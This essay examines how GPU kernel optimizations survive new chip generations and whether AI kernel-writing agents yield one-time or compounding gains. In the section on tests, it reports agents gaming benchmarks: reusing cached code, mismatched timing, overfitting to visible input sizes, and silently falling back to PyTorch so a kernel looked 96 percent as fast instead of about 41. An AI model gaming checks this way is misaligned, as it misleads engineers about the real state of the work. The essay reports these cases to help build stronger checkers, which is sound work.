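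Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The FlashAttention team's work on Blackwell is a small example, because it also sped up attention on Hopper. Rajgopal replies that an old chip can work well and still have been a bad investment. That is a fair point about the accounts, but a faster kernel is just as useful to someone who already owns the chip.

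### Which ideas last

An optimization idea tends to last if it addresses a problem that gets worse with each chip generation. Peak arithmetic speed has risen much faster than memory bandwidth, so ideas that save trips to main memory, such as tiling and the running softmax, have become more valuable. Ideas that work around one slow unit are less likely to last, because the chip maker may build a faster unit next time.

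| Technique | Where it has worked | What would end its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell, AMD's MI355X | Memory fast enough to feed the matrix units directly |
| Running softmax | The same chips | Models that stop using softmax attention |
| Dividing keys and values among processors when there are few queries | Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell | Enough queries to keep every processor busy |
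| Separate groups of threads for loading and computing | Hopper and Blackwell, but slow on the MI355X | Registers that can't move from one group to another |
| Computing some exponentials in software | B200 | A faster exponential unit, which the B300 already has |
| Data layouts for WGMMA | Hopper | Nvidia's removal of the instruction |

Even a lasting optimization needs its parameters retuned for each chip. *GEAK v4* (2026), which describes AMD's kernel-writing agents, gives an example from the model MiniMax-M3. The model's attention saves computation by processing only selected blocks of 128 tokens. The existing Triton kernel handled each block as one tile, which ran on AMD's chips but suited their matrix units and shared memory poorly. The agents therefore split each block into smaller tiles but left the running softmax unchanged.

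They also changed how the model scores the blocks when it generates text for a single query. The old kernel used the matrix units even though the second matrix had only one column. The new one uses the ordinary arithmetic units in that case and keeps the matrix units for wider inputs. Together, the changes raised output on the MI355X from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens per second, an increase of 42 percent. Neither idea is new, but somebody who knew only that tiles are good or matrix units are fast, and not when those rules stop holding, would have missed both changes.

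### Tests and tools for the next rewrite

The program that checks the kernels may be the most durable part of a kernel project. A plain PyTorch version of an operation defines the right answer on any chip, and a team can reuse it along with the test inputs. The team has to reconsider how much error to allow if the new kernel uses a narrower number format, but it rarely has to write a new checking program.

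Good tests take more work than this suggests. Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, describe Proteus, a system at the software company Databricks in which AI agents write kernels. They expected the search for fast kernels to be the hard part, but spent much of their early effort on the checker. In tests of kernels that encode the positions of words, one candidate reused compiled code from an earlier attempt, which made it look faster than it was. Another recorded a series of kernel launches and replayed them as one unit, while the baseline still launched each kernel separately. A third was fast only on the input sizes the agent could see.

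Their checker now clears leftover compiled code, times both sides the same way and keeps some test inputs hidden. It compares several timers when a result needs rechecking, measures the winners again, and flags speedups that are impossible given the chip's bandwidth and arithmetic limits. Most of these rules would be just as useful on Rubin or the MI455X as on the B200, where the team developed them.

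A program can also pass a test without running its new kernel. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KLINEAGE* that they found this while testing AdaExplore, an earlier kernel agent. Some of its programs tried to run a new kernel, caught the error when that failed, and returned PyTorch's answer instead. The answers were correct, and one such program would have scored 96 percent of the reference speed on a convolution. When the team connected the underlying kernel properly, it reached about 41 percent. They detected the substitution by making the program stop at the error, a check that anyone can add to a test on any chip.

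Profilers carry over less well, since each maker has its own. KLineage could use the same tools on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to look up stored lessons, organize kernels and run benchmarks, but its agents needed a different profiler for each company's chips. Software can handle part of the switch between chips from the same maker. AMD's *GEAK V3*, the predecessor of GEAK v4, detects which AMD chip it is running on, then adjusts the profiler and the advice it gives its agents. On AMD's RDNA 4 gaming chips, it advises them to use WMMA instructions and groups of 32 threads. The MI455X uses both, so AMD may have already done part of the work of moving to that chip.

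If a kernel comes without tests, GEAK v3 looks for them elsewhere in the code or writes them. It then locks the rules for correctness and timing before the agents change anything. An autotuner's search program also carries over to a new chip, but its stored results do not.

### Recovering what experts know

A finished expert kernel contains a lot of knowledge in a form that is hard to reuse. A reader can see that it uses tensor cores, several buffers and a particular data layout, but not which of these had to come first or what would happen without one of them. Language models have the same difficulty. They can name the common optimizations but often apply them where the required conditions aren't met.

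KLineage recovers the conditions by taking expert kernels apart:

```
K = expert kernel
until K is a plain, unoptimized kernel:
    remove or weaken one optimization
    if the new version fails its checks: note why and try another
    have the model put the optimization back, and check that too
    save both versions and the change between them
    K = the simpler version
```

The saved steps, read in reverse, lead from a plain kernel to the expert one. The expert may not have taken this route, but every step on it works. The system then groups similar steps, and a language model turns each group into a "skill card". Each card lists the optimization's purpose, where in the code it goes, its prerequisites, how much it helped and what can go wrong. It also includes code or a sketch to work from, and a record of the chips and operations on which the optimization has worked. Before a card enters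 the library, an agent given only the card must reproduce the effect on a kernel that lacks the optimization.

One of the expert kernels computed Gated DeltaNet, a layer that some models use in place of ordinary attention. In the part that computes running sums, the largest gain came from rearranging the data in shared memory first, which cut the time from 0.034 to 0.012 milliseconds. In another part, the tensor cores helped only after large matrix multiplications replaced the separate steps for each token. An agent that tried the tensor cores before making this change would see little benefit and might give up on them.

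Zhang and colleagues built a separate library for each of three chips, from five expert kernels per chip:

| Chip | Cards that passed, of those proposed | Cost of building the library |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 52 of 72 | $131 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (workstation Blackwell) | 36 of 45 | $92 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 67 of 109 | $197 |

On the two Nvidia chips, Claude Opus 4.6 used the cards to write kernels for the same five operations, starting from simple versions. Its kernels averaged 1.12 times the speed of the expert libraries. Agents given the experts' source code instead of the cards produced slower kernels in all ten cases, by factors of 1.12 to 105. On the convolution, these agents found the right tensor-core instruction but failed to combine it with the data layout and overlapped loading it needs. The comparison favors the cards somewhat, because the cards came from these same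 operations.

Kernels for other operations are a better test. An agent using a different, cheaper model wrote kernels for five new operations, and those it wrote with the H100 cards were 1.73 times as fast as those it wrote without the cards. On 100 KernelBench problems, the cards raised its average speedup over PyTorch's compiler from 1.05 to 1.32 on Nvidia hardware. The difference was much larger on Huawei's chip, which has less public code to learn from. There, the agent correctly solved all of the same 100 problems with the cards, up from 68 without them, and the average speed of its kernels rose from 0.63 to 2.09 times that of ordinary PyTorch.

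That last result matters most for new chips, which also have little public code. But the Huawei chip already had five good kernels. Engineers usually write kernels for the most important operations first, and KLineage suggests using those kernels to speed up work on the rest. This could shorten the later part of a chip's catch-up lag, but it doesn't help with the first expert kernel, which took so long on Hopper and Blackwell.

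### Do stored lessons help on the next chip?

AMD's GEAK v3 collects lessons from its agents' own work as well as from experts. During a run, it stores profiles, timings, and both failed and successful changes, so that agents don't repeat a failed idea. It also keeps lessons about particular optimizations and codebases from one run to the next. It can compare an old kernel with its optimized version and extract advice from the difference, much as KLineage does but without undoing the optimizations one at a time. When an agent needs advice, the system searches these notes along with a collection of documents on GPU optimization.

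On an MI355X, GEAK v3 made 17 Triton kernels 2.22 times as fast on average, while the simpler agent AMD built it on made them 1.25 times as fast. GEAK v3 gained only 6 percent on 12 kernels in the newer language FlyDSL. AMD doesn't measure the memory's effect separately, so the difference between the two agents could come mostly from better planning, tests or profiling.

Neither KLineage nor either version of GEAK reports a test in which lessons from one chip generation helped on the next. KLineage has cards for a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip but does not report trying either set on the other chip. Its results suggest that some general ideas carry over from one chip to another. With the cards, all five of the new kernels for Huawei's chip alternate between two buffers, the same method GPU programmers use to overlap loading with arithmetic. But the agent had found this method without the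 cards in four of the five cases, so it may have needed little help.

According to Li and colleagues at Databricks, an agent can easily misapply a detailed lesson to another operation or the next GPU. A note to unroll a certain loop for a certain input size, for example, can be exactly what the agent needs on its next attempt but wrong elsewhere. Advice to make better use of on-chip memory applies almost everywhere but is too general to help. In one long run, their system used most of its tokens to find and sort old notes, without improving its kernels. They now give the agent only a few short lessons, each with a situation, an action and a limit on where it applies.

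A card with clear conditions should cause less trouble on a new chip. An agent working on Blackwell, for example, can skip any card that lists WGMMA as a requirement. GEAK v4 also labels each lesson with the type of kernel, the chip and the workload, and uses lessons only to choose what to try, never to rule anything out or replace a measurement. Outdated advice then leads to a failed attempt, whereas a system that treated its lessons as rules might never test an idea that had failed on the old chip but would work on the new one.

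### Models and batch sizes change too

A kernel can lose its value when model designs change, even if its chip is still new. Qwen 3.5, a language model from Alibaba, uses Gated DeltaNet in place of softmax attention in some of its layers. An attention kernel can't be used in those layers, however well it fits the chip. Even the running softmax, the longest-lived idea in FlashAttention, doesn't apply there because those layers have no softmax.

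The sizes of a kernel's inputs change more often than the model does, because they depend on the number of tokens in the current requests. Library kernels must handle the whole range of sizes. Proteus instead writes separate kernels for the sizes that a server receives. Databricks reports that such kernels for parts of Qwen 3.5 ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast on the B200 as the best ones in vLLM.

The detailed example from Li and colleagues shows how narrowly such a kernel can apply. The operation updates a Gated DeltaNet layer's stored state as the model generates text. The agents' first correct kernel was slower than the original, so the system used it only as a starting point and searched for a faster kernel separately at each size. The best kernel for a single request was 1.5 times as fast as the original, and a different kernel was 1.6 times as fast for four requests at once. Li and colleagues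 consider the second kernel safe only for that size and data layout. They don't report how much faster the whole model became.

For matrix multiplication, AMD's GEAK v3 records the sizes that a program uses, tries AMD's existing library kernels on each, and stores the fastest choice in a table. The kernels can serve many models, and only the table goes out of date. VibeServe, from the University of Washington research group SyFI (2026), goes much further. Its agents write the whole serving program for one model, chip and workload, so a change in any of the three can leave the program out of date. In six case studies, VibeServe matched vLLM and SGLang on a common, heavily optimized setup and was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on less common ones.

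### Does a short life matter if rewriting is cheap?

An optimization for the B200 often doesn't need to last until Rubin arrives to be worth making. Suppose a new kernel makes a server with eight B200s 1 percent more productive. At September's rent of $6.75 per GPU-hour, that is worth 54 cents an hour. If the kernel costs $10 in model use (the budget per kernel in the KLineage tests) plus two hours of testing on one GPU, it pays for itself in less than two days.

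If a person has to check the result, adding $1,000 for a day of an engineer's time, the same kernel takes 79 days to pay for itself on one server, and the model or the typical batch size may have changed by then. On 1,000 GPUs it would still pay for itself in about 15 hours. Short-lived kernels therefore make sense for a company with a large fleet or with tests good enough to run unattended. A small company may do better with a somewhat slower library kernel that thousands of other people have already used.

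Databricks found that its agents could produce drafts much faster than it could check them, because each check needs a real GPU that is running nothing else. Specialization multiplies the number of checks. A program with 12 kernels, 10 input sizes and 3 chip generations could have 360 separate versions, and a compiler update may require testing all of them again. Specialization also creates more places where rare faults can go unnoticed. A server with a separate kernel for every batch size could have a different fault in each, like the one in AMD's software that appeared only at exactly 64 requests.

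## Does automated optimization compound, or does it mainly shorten the lag?

If agents can retune kernels cheaply for every new chip, AI companies will get more out of their hardware. The long-run effect on AI progress depends on whether this is a level gain or a compounding one. A level gain raises a company's effective computing power once, and growth then continues at the old rate. Compounding gains raise the growth rate itself, because each gain helps produce the next.

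### What a shorter lag is worth

A simple model gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers. Let a chip's effective computing power be its peak speed times its utilization u, and let u rise quickly after launch and then level off:

u(t) = m − (m − s) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of months since launch, s is the utilization at launch, and m is the utilization at which the software settles. The pace depends on τ: after τ months, programmers have closed 63 percent of the gap between s and m. If a new generation arrives every T months, the average over a generation is

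average u = m − (m − s) × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

The values s = 0.35 and m = 0.70 are roughly the utilization of attention on the H100 before and after FlashAttention-3. With these values, the software reaches 90 percent of its final speed after 9.7 months if τ is 6 months, and after five days if τ is 0.1 month, or three days.

| Months between generations | Average u, τ = 6 months | Average u, τ = 0.1 month | Gain if all chips start at launch | Gain if the company installs them evenly |
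|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.614 | 0.699 | 14% | 6% |
| 12 | 0.549 | 0.697 | 27% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.479 | 0.694 | 45% | 36% |

The last column is lower because a company that installs the same number of chips every month has few of them running while the software is still slow. Steady installation is closer to how companies buy hardware, so 6 percent is a better guide than 14 percent for a two-year cycle. The effect on a whole fleet is smaller still because older chips already run mature software.

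All of these are level gains. Suppose that peak speed triples with each generation, and that agents cut τ from 6 months to 0.1 month starting with the third:

| Generation | Peak speed | Effective power, slow catch-up throughout | Effective power, fast catch-up from generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.53 | 6.29 |
| 4 | 27 | 16.6 | 18.9 |

Effective power grows 3.4-fold from the second generation to the third, then goes back to growing threefold. The fast company's lead stays at 14 percent. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's chips, a 14 percent gain equals a little less than two months of growth, and a 6 percent gain equals less than one.

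Agents might also raise m, the utilization at which the software settles, but no program can exceed a chip's peak speed. If m is 0.70, perfect software would be at most 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as fast, which equals about five months of growth at the same rate. Only a program that does less arithmetic, like the expert version of Muon, can gain more than that. That saving comes from a better algorithm and should carry over to the next chip.

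### How much headroom is left?

Researchers disagree about how close today's software is to its performance limit. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Tim Dettmers recalls leaving research on efficient models in 2024, partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. He had already developed QLoRA, a popular method for adapting large models on limited hardware.

In the December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers applied the same view to hardware. Arithmetic becomes more efficient as transistors shrink, but moving data becomes relatively less efficient. According to the essay, GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and makers have since relied on features that each give a one-time gain, such as tensor cores, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers also considers the design of large serving systems mostly solved, and expects that even a superintelligent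 AI couldn't improve it by much.

Rubin is a partial test of this argument. It has 5.6 times the B200's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic and 2.75 times its memory bandwidth, so raw performance hasn't stalled, though these figures leave out cost. Shan and colleagues note that Rubin's tensor cores can work with 3-bit numbers, which the MI455X's can't. But going from 4 bits to 3 cuts memory traffic by only a quarter, whereas going from 16 to 8 and from 8 to 4 each halved it. Dettmers seems to be right that the gains from narrower formats are running out.

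Dan Fu, a co-author of the original FlashAttention who leads Together AI's work on kernels, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent utilization and that serving is often in the single digits. Going from 20 to 70 percent would make training 3.5 times as fast, equivalent to about 18 months of growth in chip supply. That gain is far larger than the one the model above gives for a shorter lag.

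Some of this headroom may be out of reach. Measuring a run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic against the 8-bit peak makes its utilization look lower. Low utilization in serving often reflects limited memory bandwidth, which no schedule can raise. Fu also counts on 4-bit training, which gives access to a higher peak without improving use of the old one. Together AI sells fast computing, so it has an interest in the claim that better kernels matter.

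Fu and Dettmers disagreed less about agents. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), Fu said that agents could now handle even GPU kernels, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. Even if Fu is right about the headroom, a company can go from 20 to 70 percent only once on a given chip, so the two are arguing about the size of a one-time gain.

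### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Gains compound only if they feed back into the process that produced them. The clearest published example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent. Gemini models propose programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the system includes the best ones in the prompts for the next proposals.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel picks tile sizes for each matrix it receives, using a rule that engineers had written by hand. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

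These two figures give the kernel's share of training time. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel takes 18.7 percent less time to run. If that saving is 1 percent of total training time, the kernel originally took about 5.3 percent, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. A second speedup of the same size would save only about 0.8 percent, because the kernel is now a smaller share of the run.

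Google now uses Gemini to help train Gemini, which creates a feedback loop. The resulting 1% cut in training time saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run, or lets Google do about 1% more training with the same chips.

Even under the generous assumption that Google spends the entire extra 1 percent on the next search, and that a search's yield rises in proportion to its computing power, a search that would have added 1 percent would add 1.01 percent. Google may well find another 1 percent next time, but nearly all of it would come from searching again, and only about a hundredth from the earlier success.

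Even this weak feedback would matter over enough rounds if utilization didn't reach its ceiling first. Starting from a utilization of 0.70, it would take about 30 such rounds to reach the ceiling, compared with 36 at a flat 1 percent. If there were room for a fivefold gain, as Fu's 20 percent implies, feedback would cut the number of rounds from 162 to about 80. The case for compounding is therefore stronger when there is more headroom.

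But these counts assume that the savings accumulate on a chip that never changes. A new TPU will probably need a new search for tile sizes, and part of the old gain disappears. At one round every six months, 30 rounds would take 15 years, and the chips would go through many generations in that time.

The saving in labor may be the more important benefit. Google DeepMind says kernel optimization went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A team that can run a search in days can try many more kernels and start again soon after a new TPU arrives. How much this speeds up development of the next model depends on whether a shortage of kernel experts was delaying it.

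AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's servers. The rule recovers otherwise idle capacity equal to an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google keeps this benefit for as long as it uses the rule, but the share recovered doesn't grow by itself.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported many more uses. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of its circuit designs was going into the next generation. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud still cites the original 23 and 1 percent on a product page for AlphaEvolve.

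Google may have found more savings in Gemini without publishing them. Without a series of results for the same task, it is unclear whether later rounds save more or less than the first. The 2026 update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a much larger gain than Gemini's. Klarna's software was probably less thoroughly tuned than Gemini's, which would make this another case of large gains where people had done less work before.

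### A model that cuts its own running costs

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports a larger, later case in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote and optimized the company's production kernels without human help. Together with other kernel work by the model, this cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, a related language that gives programmers more control. It also built a tool to help check that the new kernels compute the right results.

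GPT-5.6 Sol also improved the small draft model that predicts tokens in speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, started the training runs, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 percent.

OpenAI writes that such improvements compound, meaning that they multiply. A 20 percent cut in cost gives 1.25 times the output for the same money. If the 15 percent gain is separate and applies to all of the work, the total is 1.25 × 1.15, or about 1.44 times. This is still a one-time increase in the level of output. The growth rate would rise only if cheaper output led to larger or faster improvements in the next round, and OpenAI doesn't compare these gains with those from earlier rounds.

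The result does count against Dettmers's view that little is left to gain in serving software. OpenAI had been serving models at enormous scale for years, and a model still produced savings equal to about three months of growth in chip supply. Some of the savings will go to lower prices for customers instead of research, so the gain for developing the next model is smaller than the full 25 percent.

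### How a short lag could change the growth rate

The case for compounding is stronger when it covers more than a single kernel. If agents can retune everything within days, chip makers no longer need to keep old code running well on new chips. They could release chips more often and try more unusual designs, and AI companies could buy from whichever maker has chips to sell. The extra computing power could train better models, which could write better kernels and so make new kinds of model practical. Know-how from each round could make the next one quicker. Each link is plausible, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

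A faster release schedule would have the largest effect. If peak speed triples every 24 months, it rises ninefold in four years, compared with 81-fold if it triples every 12 months. That gain depends on each release improving speed as much as before. If makers instead split the same improvement across two releases, the growth rate would not change.

Slow software doesn't seem to be holding the schedule back. In the model above, with τ = 6 months, going from a two-year to a one-year cycle lowers average utilization from 0.614 to 0.549. A chip maker that could triple peak speed every year would hardly give that up over an 11 percent loss. The recent delays had other causes, which better kernels wouldn't have fixed. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia asked for faster memory in Rubin than the industry standard required, and that memory suppliers had to rework their chips, which held up production.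 AMD's MI455X racks had trouble with the connections between GPUs and needed more than 550 extra signal-boosting chips each.

There is more evidence that agents can make unusual chips usable. Meta runs its models on several kinds of accelerator, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent system that writes kernels for them. In one case study, the system merged several operations and tuned the tile sizes, which made most of the tested configurations 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast. Development took hours instead of weeks, which makes it practical for a company to support a chip that it uses for only a few models.

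In Huang and colleagues' tests on Arm processors, agents adapted less reliably to Arm's newer, less familiar matrix tiles than to an established instruction set. On the established set, the best agent's kernels were 2.74 times as fast as those in ncnn, a general-purpose library. Against kernels that Arm had tuned itself, the best result was 0.70 times as fast. A chip designer who drops familiar instructions today would still need human experts for the most important kernels.

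It is also too early to see whether easier kernel rewriting affects chip design, because a chip takes years to design. AMD was already presenting the MI455X in mid-2025, before agents could write kernels at the level they reached in 2026, so its new instruction set can't be a response to them. If easier rewriting does lead to a better design, the benefit is a one-time gain unless the design also allows larger improvements in every later generation.

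The change is easiest to see in the supply of usable chips. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X, partly because of poor software, and skipped the next two chips, but it has agreed to deploy the MI455X. Anthropic has also chosen AMD hardware, after Claude's quick start on the MI355X. International Business Times points out that customers could then choose chips by availability and price as well as performance. Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but now rate its chances as great if it can build its racks and give its programmers enough GPUs.

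Software is only one reason for these deals. AMD has also promised OpenAI and Meta stock that could be worth about 105 percent of what they pay for the hardware, if they buy enough and the share price reaches $600. Being able to use more suppliers would give an AI company a one-time increase in the chips it can buy. The whole industry would grow faster only if competition led to faster investment in factories. In the short run, AMD and Nvidia draw on the same tight supply of memory, so part of one company's gain comes at the other's expense.

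Better models write better kernels. When researchers used language models in place of Triton's compiler, each newer GPT model came closer to the compiler's speed on matrix multiplication, and GPT-6 Astra matched it. A later model may beat the compiler, but the possible gains shrink as kernels approach the chip's limit. Hari and colleagues also found that, within single runs, further attempts brought little improvement once a kernel was near its computed speed limit. Stronger models therefore help software reach the hardware's limit sooner, but they don't raise that limit.

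Accumulated know-how has a similar limit. Nobody has yet shown that lessons from one chip generation help agents on the next, but suppose they do, and that τ halves each time. With two years between generations, average utilization would develop like this:

| τ, months | Average u | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.614 | |
| 3 | 0.656 | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.678 | 3.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.689 | 1.6% |

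Here learning compounds perfectly, but each gain in computing power is about half the size of the one before. The lag can't fall below zero, so even with very fast learning, there is soon little lag left to remove.

New model designs are different because utilization doesn't limit their gains. A design that needs half the arithmetic for the same result lets every chip do twice as much, including later generations of chips. Whether anyone pursues such a design can depend on kernels. Dettmers gives the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet depended on one of the first programs to run convolutions on several GPUs. More recently, the layers that replace ordinary attention in Qwen 3.5 also need their own kernels.

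An untuned kernel can make a good design look bad. If a new layer needs half the arithmetic but its first kernel runs at a fifth of the speed of a tuned one, the new layer takes 2.5 times as long as the layer it was meant to replace, and a researcher may abandon it. An agent that writes a decent kernel overnight makes the comparison fairer and lets a team test more ideas. If those tests keep producing better designs, the agent could raise the growth rate of AI progress.

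How often this happens is unknown. AlexNet is one case from long before agents, but nobody has counted the designs that failed because they lacked a good kernel. Dettmers doubts that much is left to find, because he thinks the transformer (the design behind today's language models) is close to the physical optimum. Of all these links, this one could change the growth rate most without waiting for chip makers, but it has the least data.

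### More researchers or better ones?

Writers on AI-driven research treat faster software as one part of a larger loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems would add to the research workforce, the larger workforce would build better AI systems, and these would expand the workforce again. It notes that older technologies had such loops too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. The share of the work that AI takes over may be new.

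Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and for much of that time speed grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. Better tools may have mostly made up for each generation of chips being harder to design than the last. Similarly, as chips grow more complicated, kernel agents may be needed just to keep the lag from getting longer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI progress can feed back into research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. A gain in efficiency is like having more automated researchers with the same abilities.

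Faster kernels mainly have this second effect. If the cost of running a model falls by 20 percent, a company can run 25 percent more copies for the same money, but each copy is no more capable than before. The paper argues that having more researchers can't always make up for lower ability. It finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is right, running more copies of a model eventually stops helping unless the model improves.

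Efficient kernels can also contribute to capability, because a company can use the computing power it saves to train a larger model or speed up experiments. The intelligence-explosion report lists limited computing power for experiments as one of the things that could slow the loop. Better utilization directly eases that limit, but only up to the ceiling.

None of this establishes how strong the feedback loop is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that positive feedback doesn't by itself imply runaway growth. Improved AI has to help with the tasks that limit research, and the extra research has to lead to better AI. A company with perfect kernels could still be short of chips, data or good ideas.

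Measuring how much kernels contribute would require a model that treats hardware and software separately, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work. The distinction matters because a better training algorithm adds to everything that comes later, while a kernel schedule for the B200 loses much of its value when the company replaces the chip.

### When a new generation comes every year

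One could accept all of this and still object that "level gain" understates the benefit. Chip makers are moving toward yearly releases, so the lag comes back every year, and a company with good agents avoids it each time. Hari and colleagues go further and call AI help a necessity because, without it, many developers may not finish optimizing for one GPU generation before the next becomes available.

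The model supports the objection up to a point. The gain from fast catch-up depends on the lag relative to the time between generations, so the same six-month τ reduces output more as releases speed up. With yearly generations and even installation, fast catch-up raises output by 17 percent. Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter, so getting 17 percent more work out of that much hardware would be worth up to $3.4 billion. In the extreme case, new chips would arrive so quickly that software with slow catch-up never got past its launch speed, and fast catch-up would double a company's output (0.70 / 0.35).

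Automated optimization is valuable for as long as the agents keep up with new chips, but its gains don't compound. At 2.3-fold growth a year, a lasting 17 percent advantage puts a company about ten weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. After a year, when it has retuned everything for another chip, its lead is still about ten weeks.
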